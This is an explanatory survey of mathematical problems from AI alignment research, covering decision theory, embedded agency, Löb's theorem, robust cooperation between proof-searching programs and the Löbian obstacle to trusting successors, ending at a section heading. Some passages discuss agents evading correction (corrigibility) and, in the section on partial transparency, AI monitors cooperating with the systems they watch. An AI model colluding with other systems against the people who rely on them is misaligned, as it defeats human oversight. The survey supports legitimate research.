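# Mathematical problems from AI alignment and their standing as a research area

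## Where the problems come from and the concepts they use

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. Much of the research is experimental, but some of the questions are mathematical. When do two programs that can read each other's code cooperate? What probability should a reasoner give to a theorem that nobody has proved yet? How much do a person's choices reveal about what they value? These questions draw on logic, probability, game theory and the theory of computation. They all concern agents, meaning anything that one can usefully model as choosing actions based on beliefs and goals.

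Many of these questions go back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014), argued that testing alone could not justify trust in a machine more intelligent than people, because such a machine might find strategies its testers had never imagined. The paper cited a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, tasked with making an oscillator, turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution.

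Besides tests, Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why the system solves it. The explanation had to wait until somebody built the system, but work on the statement could start at once. They took computer chess as their model. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the full tree, but without that idea it is hard to say what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to describe general intelligence in a similar way. The analogy is a large part of their argument but does not settle it. They grant that application has often come before theory, and they argue for the opposite order because of the harm a mistake would do.

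### The agent of classical theory

A theory of ideal agents already existed, and its core is the rule of expected utility. To evaluate an option, multiply the utility u of each possible outcome by its probability p and add the results, EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …, then choose the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule its best-known foundation in 1944. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy the following four conditions exactly when some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

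- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

The theorem also fixes the utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4.

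The money pump is a familiar defence of transitivity. Someone who will swap A for B, B for C, and then pay to swap C for A ends up with A again and less money. Independence is easier to doubt. Many people prefer a certain 2,400 dollars to a lottery that pays 2,500 with probability 33%, 2,400 with probability 66% and otherwise nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 dollars from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so no utility function fits both preferences. The economist Maurice Allais published this paradox in 1953.

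In the classical theory, a reasoner updates beliefs by Bayes's rule, P(h|e) = P(e|h)·P(h)/P(e), which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal probability. Three heads in a row are certain if the coin is two-headed and have probability 1/8 if it is fair, so they raise the probability that it is two-headed from 1/2 to 8/9. The rule only moves probability among the hypotheses the reasoner started with, so if the coin actually lands heads nine times in ten, the first tail makes the reasoner certain that it is fair.

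AIXI, a model Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, applies both rules to every computable environment. It gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can produce, updates by Bayes's rule and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, he knows how each would respond to each button, and he never has to think about his own brain. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. An AI system is in Emmy's position and has none of Alexei's advantages.

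### What changes inside the world

Part of Emmy's world consists of other reasoners, some of whom may resemble her. The standard example of a difficulty between reasoners is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. With one choice of numbers, and Row's payoff first, the game looks like this:

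| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gains a point by defecting, whatever Column does. The same holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game only by the ordering of the four payoffs, so the particular numbers do not matter. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another, and at equilibrium both players choose each move with probability 1/3.

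Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Ordinary causal reasoning favors defection because it treats the copy's move as fixed while the program's own move varies. But identical programs in identical positions make identical moves, so the outcomes worth 3 and 0 cannot occur. The program gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. A better theory would have to specify what else changes when a program's output changes. This is hard in general, since the opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or might match the program only 98% of the time.

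An agent's knowledge of itself can cause problems even when no other agents are involved. Demski and Garrabrant offer an agent a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent already knows which it will take, the probability that it takes the other is zero, and conditioning on that event means dividing zero by zero. If the agent decides by searching for proofs, Löb's theorem (a result about what a theory can prove about its own proofs) can even lead to a proof that taking the ten yields nothing. It isn't enough for the agent to be slightly uncertain of its own behaviour, as real machines arguably are. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The probability of turning right is above zero, but the agent judges the right-hand path by what happens to agents with damaged circuits.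 The example leaves open whether a subtler form of uncertainty would work.

Emmy also lacks Alexei's command of logic. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, so a reasoner who knows a premise must know all its consequences. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that sends a ball down one of two chutes. On the standard theory, anyone who knows exactly which machine is in the box knows where the ball will come out, but a real reasoner could study the full plans and still have to guess. Researchers call this logical uncertainty.

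A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a proof in it is a finite sequence of formulas that a computer can check step by step. The usual system for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA). It has a few axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA contains a sentence that is true exactly when the ball drops into the top chute. Because numbers can encode proofs, PA also contains, for each sentence φ, a sentence □φ meaning that φ has a proof in PA.

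Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has some sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted within it. His second theorem shows that no such system can prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against reading them as showing that some truths are beyond all proof. Each theorem concerns a given system, and a sentence that cannot be proved in one system may be provable in another.

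The second theorem matters once an agent can change itself or build a successor. Suppose an agent acts only on what PA proves and wants to approve a successor that works the same way. A blanket approval would rest on the principle that whatever PA proves is true. That principle implies that PA never proves 0 = 1, meaning that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The agent therefore cannot justify, by its own standards, blanket trust in a reasoner just like itself.

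Idealised agents also differ in how far they are from being computable. A function is computable if some program returns its value for every input and then stops. No program solves Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. But the problem is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. One can guess "no", run the given program, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, but while the program keeps running there is no general way to know whether "no" is final. No program can exactly implement an ideal agent that is limit computable but not computable, though one can run a program that approaches it and use the current guess at any time.

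### The list of 2014

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few people were studying, that were more relevant to alignment than to AI in general, and that would be unsafe to leave to AI systems. They omitted program verification, for instance, because it already had an active community. Their six topics contain fourteen named technical problems and one, on how to act under moral uncertainty, that they label philosophical.

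| Topic | Named technical problems | What they ask |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Naturalized induction; ontology identification | How should a reasoner learn about a world that contains it, and where in its model are the things its goal refers to? |
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals; logical counterfactuals | What would follow if a deterministic program chose differently? |
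| Logical uncertainty | Impossible possibilities; logical priors | How should a limited reasoner assign probabilities to unproved sentences? |
| Vingean reflection | Vingean reflection; Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust a more intelligent one whose actions it cannot predict? |
| Error tolerance | Corrigibility; utility indifference; domesticity | How can an agent accept correction, or keep its impact low, without an incentive to evade the rule? |
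| Value specification | Multi-level world-models; ambiguity identification; operator modeling | How can a system learn what its operators want, and notice what its training data leave open? |

Some entries on the list are closer to well-defined mathematical problems than others. The entry on utility indifference is close to a problem that could be settled, namely whether there is a utility function whose maximiser switches preferences on demand, with no incentive to cause or prevent the switch. The question in the corrigibility entry is what sort of reasoning can reflect the fact that an agent is incomplete and perhaps dangerously flawed. Answering it requires a definition, but the question provides no way to tell whether a definition is right. Most entries are like this. A few results already existed. In 2013, Hutter and three colleagues defined an attractive prior over logical sentences,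 and Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computable procedure approximates it.

### Embedded agency

Five years later Demski and Garrabrant, also at MIRI, reorganised the list around the embedded agent. Such an agent has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as its environment. From these features they derived four groups of problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (making successors or helpers that keep to the original goal) and subsystem alignment (keeping an agent's parts from working against it).

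Demski and Garrabrant call their programme "largely a refactoring" of Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda, but the motive changed more than the problems did. Soares and Fallenstein presented their problems as valuable to understand for alignment, while Demski and Garrabrant present theirs as an intellectual puzzle, closer to science than to engineering. They say they do not expect future systems to fail because those systems are "bad at counterfactuals". They worry that developers will build powerful systems while using the wrong basic concepts. This makes the programme more inviting to a theorist but harder to judge, because no particular failure of a real system would count for or against it.

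*Embedded Agency* is an informal survey, and for years the claim that AIXI-like agents fail once they become part of the world was asserted more often than proved. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) proved it for one natural variant, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else it sees. They placed the agent in about the simplest environment possible, where each reward copies the bit the agent just output. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this pattern, because the probability it assigns to the correct reward repeatedly falls short of 1 by a fixed margin.

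Wyeth and Hutter turned an old, general objection into a theorem and a set of open problems, but the theorem is narrower than the objection. In the proof, an adversary picks the agent's actions, and they do not know whether the agent would ever choose those actions itself. The agent's probabilities also sum to less than 1, and rescaling them in the standard way removes the failure in every deterministic environment.

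### Five questions

Not every problem on these lists has developed that far, and a question can be well motivated without being mathematical. Critch (2016) wrote *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* for mathematicians and logicians, and left out the case for relevance because he thought intrinsic interest would mostly decide whether they took up a problem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, appeals to civic purpose as well as intrinsic interest, and sorts the problems by mathematical field. Five questions help establish how far a given problem has developed.

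1. Can it be stated without mentioning AI? If so, people with no view about the future of AI can understand it, work on it and recognise a solution.
2. Does it have theorems? Definitions and examples may be a necessary start, but a theorem shows that the definitions have consequences their inventors did not simply put in.
3. Has it passed refereeing in an established field? Logicians, game theorists and statisticians know which results are old and which assumptions do the work.
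4. Do outsiders continue it? Work that only its founders and their colleagues extend may depend on one institution's interests or money.
5. Does it return anything to alignment? A problem can do well on the other four counts and leave the people who build or oversee AI systems with nothing that they would design, measure or rule out differently.

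## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player's move can influence the other's. Suppose instead that each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code before it outputs C (cooperate) or D (defect). The payoffs stay the same, but a player who switches to another program may now change the opponent's move. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a Nash equilibrium of this game.

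Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, but so are two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. A program can refer to its own text through a standard trick called quining. The two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s.

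CliqueBot is brittle because two copies defect against each other if one has an extra blank line or is translated into another programming language. A list of approved programs would help a little, but whoever writes the list would have to do all the reasoning in advance. A program could also run its opponent to see what it does, but if both do this, neither finishes.

At a MIRI workshop in 2013, Barasz and colleagues studied programs that look for proofs. Their FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

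FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself because of a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. This case is much less obvious, since each program seems to be waiting for the other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version with limited proof length. All of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

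### Löb's theorem

The notation PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves φ, and □φ is the sentence "φ has a proof in PA". Löb's theorem states that, for any sentence P, if PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it already proves, even though the implication means only that P is true if PA can prove it. If P is 0 = 1, the implication means that PA is consistent, and the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the obstacle to an agent's trust in a successor like itself.

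The proof needs three facts about provability:

- If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ, because PA can check any particular proof.
- PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ), because proofs of φ → χ and of φ combine into a proof of χ.
- PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ, because PA can carry out the reasoning behind the first fact.

It also needs a self-referential sentence. The diagonal lemma, which is used to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorems, gives a sentence ψ for which PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → P). In other words, PA proves that ψ is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then P". Now assume that PA ⊢ □P → P.

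1. By the choice of ψ, PA ⊢ ψ → (□ψ → P).
2. The first fact puts a box around this implication, and two uses of the second fact distribute the box: PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □P).
3. The third fact gives PA ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □P.
4. With the assumption, this becomes PA ⊢ □ψ → P.
5. But □ψ → P is equivalent to ψ, so PA ⊢ ψ.
6. By the first fact, PA ⊢ □ψ. Together with step 4, this gives PA ⊢ P.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

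Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, and PA proves this from the code, so PA ⊢ □A → B. Likewise PA ⊢ □B → A. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, so PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

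Vladimir Slepnev first found this result, in an unpublished draft. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives it again in an appendix as an example of program equilibrium. The argument requires only that each program cooperates when it finds the right proof. The programs therefore need not be copies, and FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems include a common core strong enough for the argument.

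Two FairBots cooperate because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation, even though mutual defection looks just as self-consistent. A program that looked for a proof of defection, and cooperated if it found none, would defect against its own copy by the same reasoning. A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. FairBot is unexploitable, so no opponent can get a payoff of 3 against it, and neither player gains by switching to another program.

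### PrudentBot and provability logic

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and defend their view with a deliberately silly example. A cold virus that could mutate into something worse, but doesn't, is formally a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

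The improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X only if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

Both programs depend on their opponents only through statements about provability. Write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. With FB, PB and DB for FairBot, PrudentBot and DefectBot, the definitions become:

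- FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)
- PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) and □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

The premise ¬□⊥ in the second line means that PA is consistent, and with this premise a proof in PA+1 becomes a proof in PA. Barasz and colleagues call programs of this kind modal agents, because their formulas belong to Gödel–Löb provability logic, a modal logic that treats □ as an operator with its own rules. A fixed-point theorem of this logic guarantees that the formulas of any two modal agents have exactly one joint solution, up to provable equivalence. One can therefore calculate how modal agents act toward each other from their formulas alone, without searching for proofs.

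The calculation goes in stages, which logicians call worlds of a Kripke model. At stage n, □φ counts as true if φ was true at all earlier stages. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every boxed statement is true there. Since the formulas refer to opponents only inside boxes, the earlier stages determine each program's move at the current one. A boxed statement can switch from true to false but never back, and the formulas contain only finitely many, so the moves eventually stop changing. The final move is the one the program actually makes.

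| Move | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

The table also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. At stage 0, PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot, but ¬□⊥ is false, so the second condition excludes that stage. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both conditions, the second condition would include stage 0, and PrudentBot would defect against its own copy. In terms of proofs, proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that PA does not prove the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates". PA cannot prove this without proving its own consistency.

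The full set of results is as follows, with the row program's move and payoff first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (0, 3) | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (0, 3) |
| DefectBot | D, C (3, 0) | D, D (1, 1) | D, D (1, 1) | D, D (1, 1) |
| FairBot | C, C (2, 2) | D, D (1, 1) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |
| PrudentBot | D, C (3, 0) | D, D (1, 1) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |

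Against these four opponents, PrudentBot earns a total of 8 points, FairBot 7, DefectBot 6 and CooperateBot 4. The ranking depends on which opponents are included. For any program, somebody can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program, so no program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal and left the question open.

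They did prove that something like its second condition is unavoidable. If a modal agent considers only how the opponent treats it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

### Limits on proof length

The original FairBot could never run on a computer, because it searches through infinitely many proofs. Critch replaced it with FairBot_k, which searches only proofs of at most k characters. The notation □_k φ means "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Löb's argument might no longer work under this length limit, because every step makes the proof longer.

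Critch's bounded version concerns a family of sentences p(k), one for each number k, and a limit f(k) on proof length. Suppose a formal system proves, for all k, that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k). If f grows fast enough, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Writing down the number k takes about log k digits, so applying a general proof to a particular k adds about log k characters. Proving that a given proof of length n exists takes some number of characters, E(n). The limit f(k) has to outgrow E applied to any fixed multiple of log k. If E(n) is proportional to n, as Critch considered realistic, f(k) = k is far more than enough.

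Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. By the theorem, FairBot_k therefore cooperates with its copy for all large k. Critch also proved a more general result, in which the two programs may have different code and budgets. Each program only has to search for a proof that its opponent cooperates, within a budget that increases with the length of the opponent's code, and cooperate if it finds one.

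The work passed refereeing in an established field and appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Stevens (2016) had doubted whether the theorem applied as directly as Critch suggested, but allowed that the proof might be correct. In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking problems for a repository of open questions at Levine's request. The model proposed a repair, and on July 28 Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis.

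Levine's version of the open problem requires the "internal domination" that the theorem needs, which suggests where the gap was. In the 2016 version, the hypothesis is only that f in fact grows fast enough. But the proof uses this inside the formal system, so the system must be able to prove it.

A small example shows that it is not enough for f to grow fast enough in fact. Suppose the system is consistent, and let f(k) be k if no proof of 0 = 1 has at most k characters, and 0 otherwise. Then f(k) always equals k, which is fast enough. Now let p(k) be 0 = 1. The system can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof of at most f(k) characters. If f(k) is k, this holds by definition, and if f(k) is 0, it holds because no proof has length 0. The conditions of the uncorrected theorem are therefore met, but its conclusion, that the system proves 0 = 1, is false.

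FairBot_k avoids this problem because its budget is k. To be sure that it cooperates with its copy, one still needs a suitable bound on E for an actual formal system, and Critch had only estimated such a bound.

### A concrete system, checked by computer

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) supplied such a system and a bound in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Their system S is PA with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one of the constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

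In place of Critch's estimate, they proved that if a sentence has a proof of length n, S can prove that such a proof exists, using a proof whose length is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. A polynomial bound is weaker than a proportional one, but it suffices because Löb's argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k. So for S, the cooperation of two bounded FairBots no longer depends on any assumption about proof lengths. It is still unknown how large k must be, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

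The team also formalised everything in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long, of which about 96,000 are for the polynomial bound. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. Lean checks each step of the proofs, so a reader who wants to trust the theorems only has to check that the ten definitions at the base match the intended concepts.

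#### DupocBot against CupodBot

In a 2022 paper, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell listed matchups whose outcomes they could not prove. One was between DupocBot, their name for the bounded FairBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and its mirror image CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), with the same budget k for both. Duclaux and colleagues settled this matchup for S with a symmetry argument they call transposition.

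Swapping the two action constants, C and D, throughout a proof in S gives another proof of the same length, because the axioms of PA do not contain these constants and S includes the extra axiom in both orders. A sentence therefore has a proof within budget k exactly when the swapped sentence does. Swapping C and D in DupocBot's code, including in the sentence it tries to prove, produces CupodBot.

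One technical obstacle is that sentences of arithmetic refer to programs by number, and swapping the action constants leaves an ordinary numeral unchanged. The team therefore built names for programs out of these constants, so that swapping them turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

It follows that exchanging C and D in both programs of a match reverses both moves. When DupocBot plays CupodBot, this exchange turns each program into the other. The match is the same with the players swapped, but both moves are reversed, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it never cooperates while its opponent defects. It must therefore defect while CupodBot cooperates, whatever the budget.

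The proof is short, but it relies on the symmetry between C and D that the team built into S. Critch, Dennis and Russell had asked about an unspecified extension of PA. In a system that wrote C as 1 and D as 0, matching proofs might differ in length, and the argument would fail.

#### A corrected example

The same 2022 paper describes DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". The paper gives an example in which DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that DIMCID defects against every opponent when its budget is large enough.

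Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". The sentence DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to "p or q". A proof of p becomes a proof of "p or q" with one short step, so if p is provable, DIMCID defects and p is true. S can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem S proves p, and DIMCID defects whatever the opponent does. Once again the intuitive reading of a self-referential program was wrong, and this time it misled specialists. This is a good reason to check such results by machine.

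#### What it costs to prove that a search failed

The Lean development decides 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs (including each program paired with itself). The other nine depend on a question about the lengths of proofs.

Suppose a program searches, within budget k, for a proof that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved sentence false, which is impossible because S proves only truths. So the search fails and the program defects, but no proof within budget k shows that it does. A proof that a search has failed can therefore exceed the budget of the search itself.

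This matters whenever one program's move depends on another program's failed search. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot itself. Against DupocBot this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot should cooperate in return, but it does so only if it can prove, within k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols found nothing. If no such proof exists, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

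A proof that short would settle a question in logic that does not involve programs or games. For each number n, S can prove that no proof in S of length up to n ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of this has length at least n^ε for some ε > 0. It is not known whether one exists with only about n symbols.

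The bounded PrudentBot's behavior also depends on whether the short proofs exist. If both of its conditions have the same budget k, it cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot when the proofs exist, and defects against both when they do not. The unbounded PrudentBot could use the stronger system PA+1, but Duclaux and colleagues point out that the bounded version has no stronger system to move to, "only a larger budget".

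### When programs see only part of each other

Real AI systems seldom have each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a signal about their opponent, which assigns probabilities to the programs it might be. A program cooperates if enough of that probability falls on opponents it would cooperate with if it could read their code. They measured transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes.

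In simulations with eight programs, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs required a probability of 0.8 and the signals reflected how opponents behave, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it as the more successful programs spread. The paper also proves that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the original game.

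Cooperation between AI systems can be undesirable. Some safety methods have AI systems criticise or monitor one another, and if those systems cooperate, they are colluding against the people who rely on them. The results suggest that designers should control how much such systems can learn about each other. This is a concrete benefit to alignment research, though so far the evidence comes from a handful of very small programs. Duclaux and colleagues expect large language models to behave similarly but have not tested this.

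### Running the opponent instead

Programs can also cooperate robustly without proof search. Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that they can run each other without looping forever if they add some randomness. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each run may start another, but eventually one run cooperates outright and each earlier run copies that move in turn. With ε = 0.05, this takes about twenty runs on average.

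A player who submits DefectBot against this program gets 3 points with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.1, compared with 2 from cooperating. Levine reports that proponents consider simulation more robust than Löb's argument and "less mind-bending". Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have since characterised the equilibria that such programs can reach.

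Simulation has strong practical advantages. It needs no formal system and does not depend on the length of a proof. Duclaux and colleagues, by contrast, describe the proof searches in their own work as computationally impractical, and they establish what the programs do without running them. However, Oesterheld's program is slightly exploitable because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, which FairBot never does. It also shares FairBot's fault of cooperating with CooperateBot. Logical inductors could give a program a degree of confidence in what an opponent will do before a proof or simulation is complete, which neither method does.

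The two methods also work together, a topic discussed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Suppose the original FairBot meets Oesterheld's program. If FairBot cooperates, Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate, either outright or by copying FairBot. So if PA proves that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate, FairBot cooperates, which makes the proved statement true. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the statement, and both programs cooperate.

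Oesterheld and Conitzer have also studied people who delegate a game to agents and cannot predict how the agents will play. They look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the agents' available actions and incentives that are sure to leave none of these people worse off than if each had told their agent to play the original game as well as it could.

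## An agent's trust in a successor that reasons as it does

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate, but it hinders an agent that wants to build a better version of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. They asked whether it could approve a successor that follows the same rule, which could then approve another, and so on. "Tiling" refers to the rule repeating from each agent to the next, like tiles across a floor.

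The problem arises even if the agent never changes its code. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so the agent has to reason about what that future self will do.

### Where the proof breaks down

Let T be the theory in which the agent proves things, such as PA or ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), and let G be its goal. To approve a successor that also uses T, the agent must prove that building it leads to G. The natural argument has four steps:

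1. The successor takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b leads to G. The agent can see this in the successor's code.
2. So for whatever action b the successor takes, □(b leads to G) is true.
3. Whatever T proves is true, so b does lead to G.
4. Building the successor therefore leads to G.

T can prove the first two steps. Step 3 requires □φ → φ, where φ is "b leads to G", and by Löb's theorem T proves this implication only if it already proves φ. The agent doesn't know which b the successor will choose, so it would have to prove in advance that every available action leads to G, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

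*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers a more detailed case, in which an agent has a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted program that suggests better actions. The agent follows a suggestion only if the program supplies a valid proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this design is safe. But if T could support the same argument for a successor, T would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, making the fallback the worst policy available.

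Adding □φ → φ to T as an axiom, where □ refers to the enlarged theory, makes the enlarged theory inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. The same argument works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent using plain ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button at once. A solution to the Löbian obstacle must therefore allow harmless successors without allowing endless delay.

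The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares found a further problem. The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on as it is, but it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If its theory were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, and by luck it might adopt the best possible policy. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on.

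A related problem affects logics of knowledge and belief common in game theory, computer science and philosophy. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two that remain consistent.

An agent could hold the soundness of T as a belief outside T, much as people trust their own reasoning without proving it sound. It could then accept a proof in T from any source. But if this belief affects its actions, the agent reasons with T plus the belief, and so does a successor of the same design. Trust in T does not extend to this stronger system. Trust in T is therefore enough when the successor only supplies valid proofs in T, whatever else it believes, but not when the successor acts on all its beliefs.

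### Weaker and weaker successors

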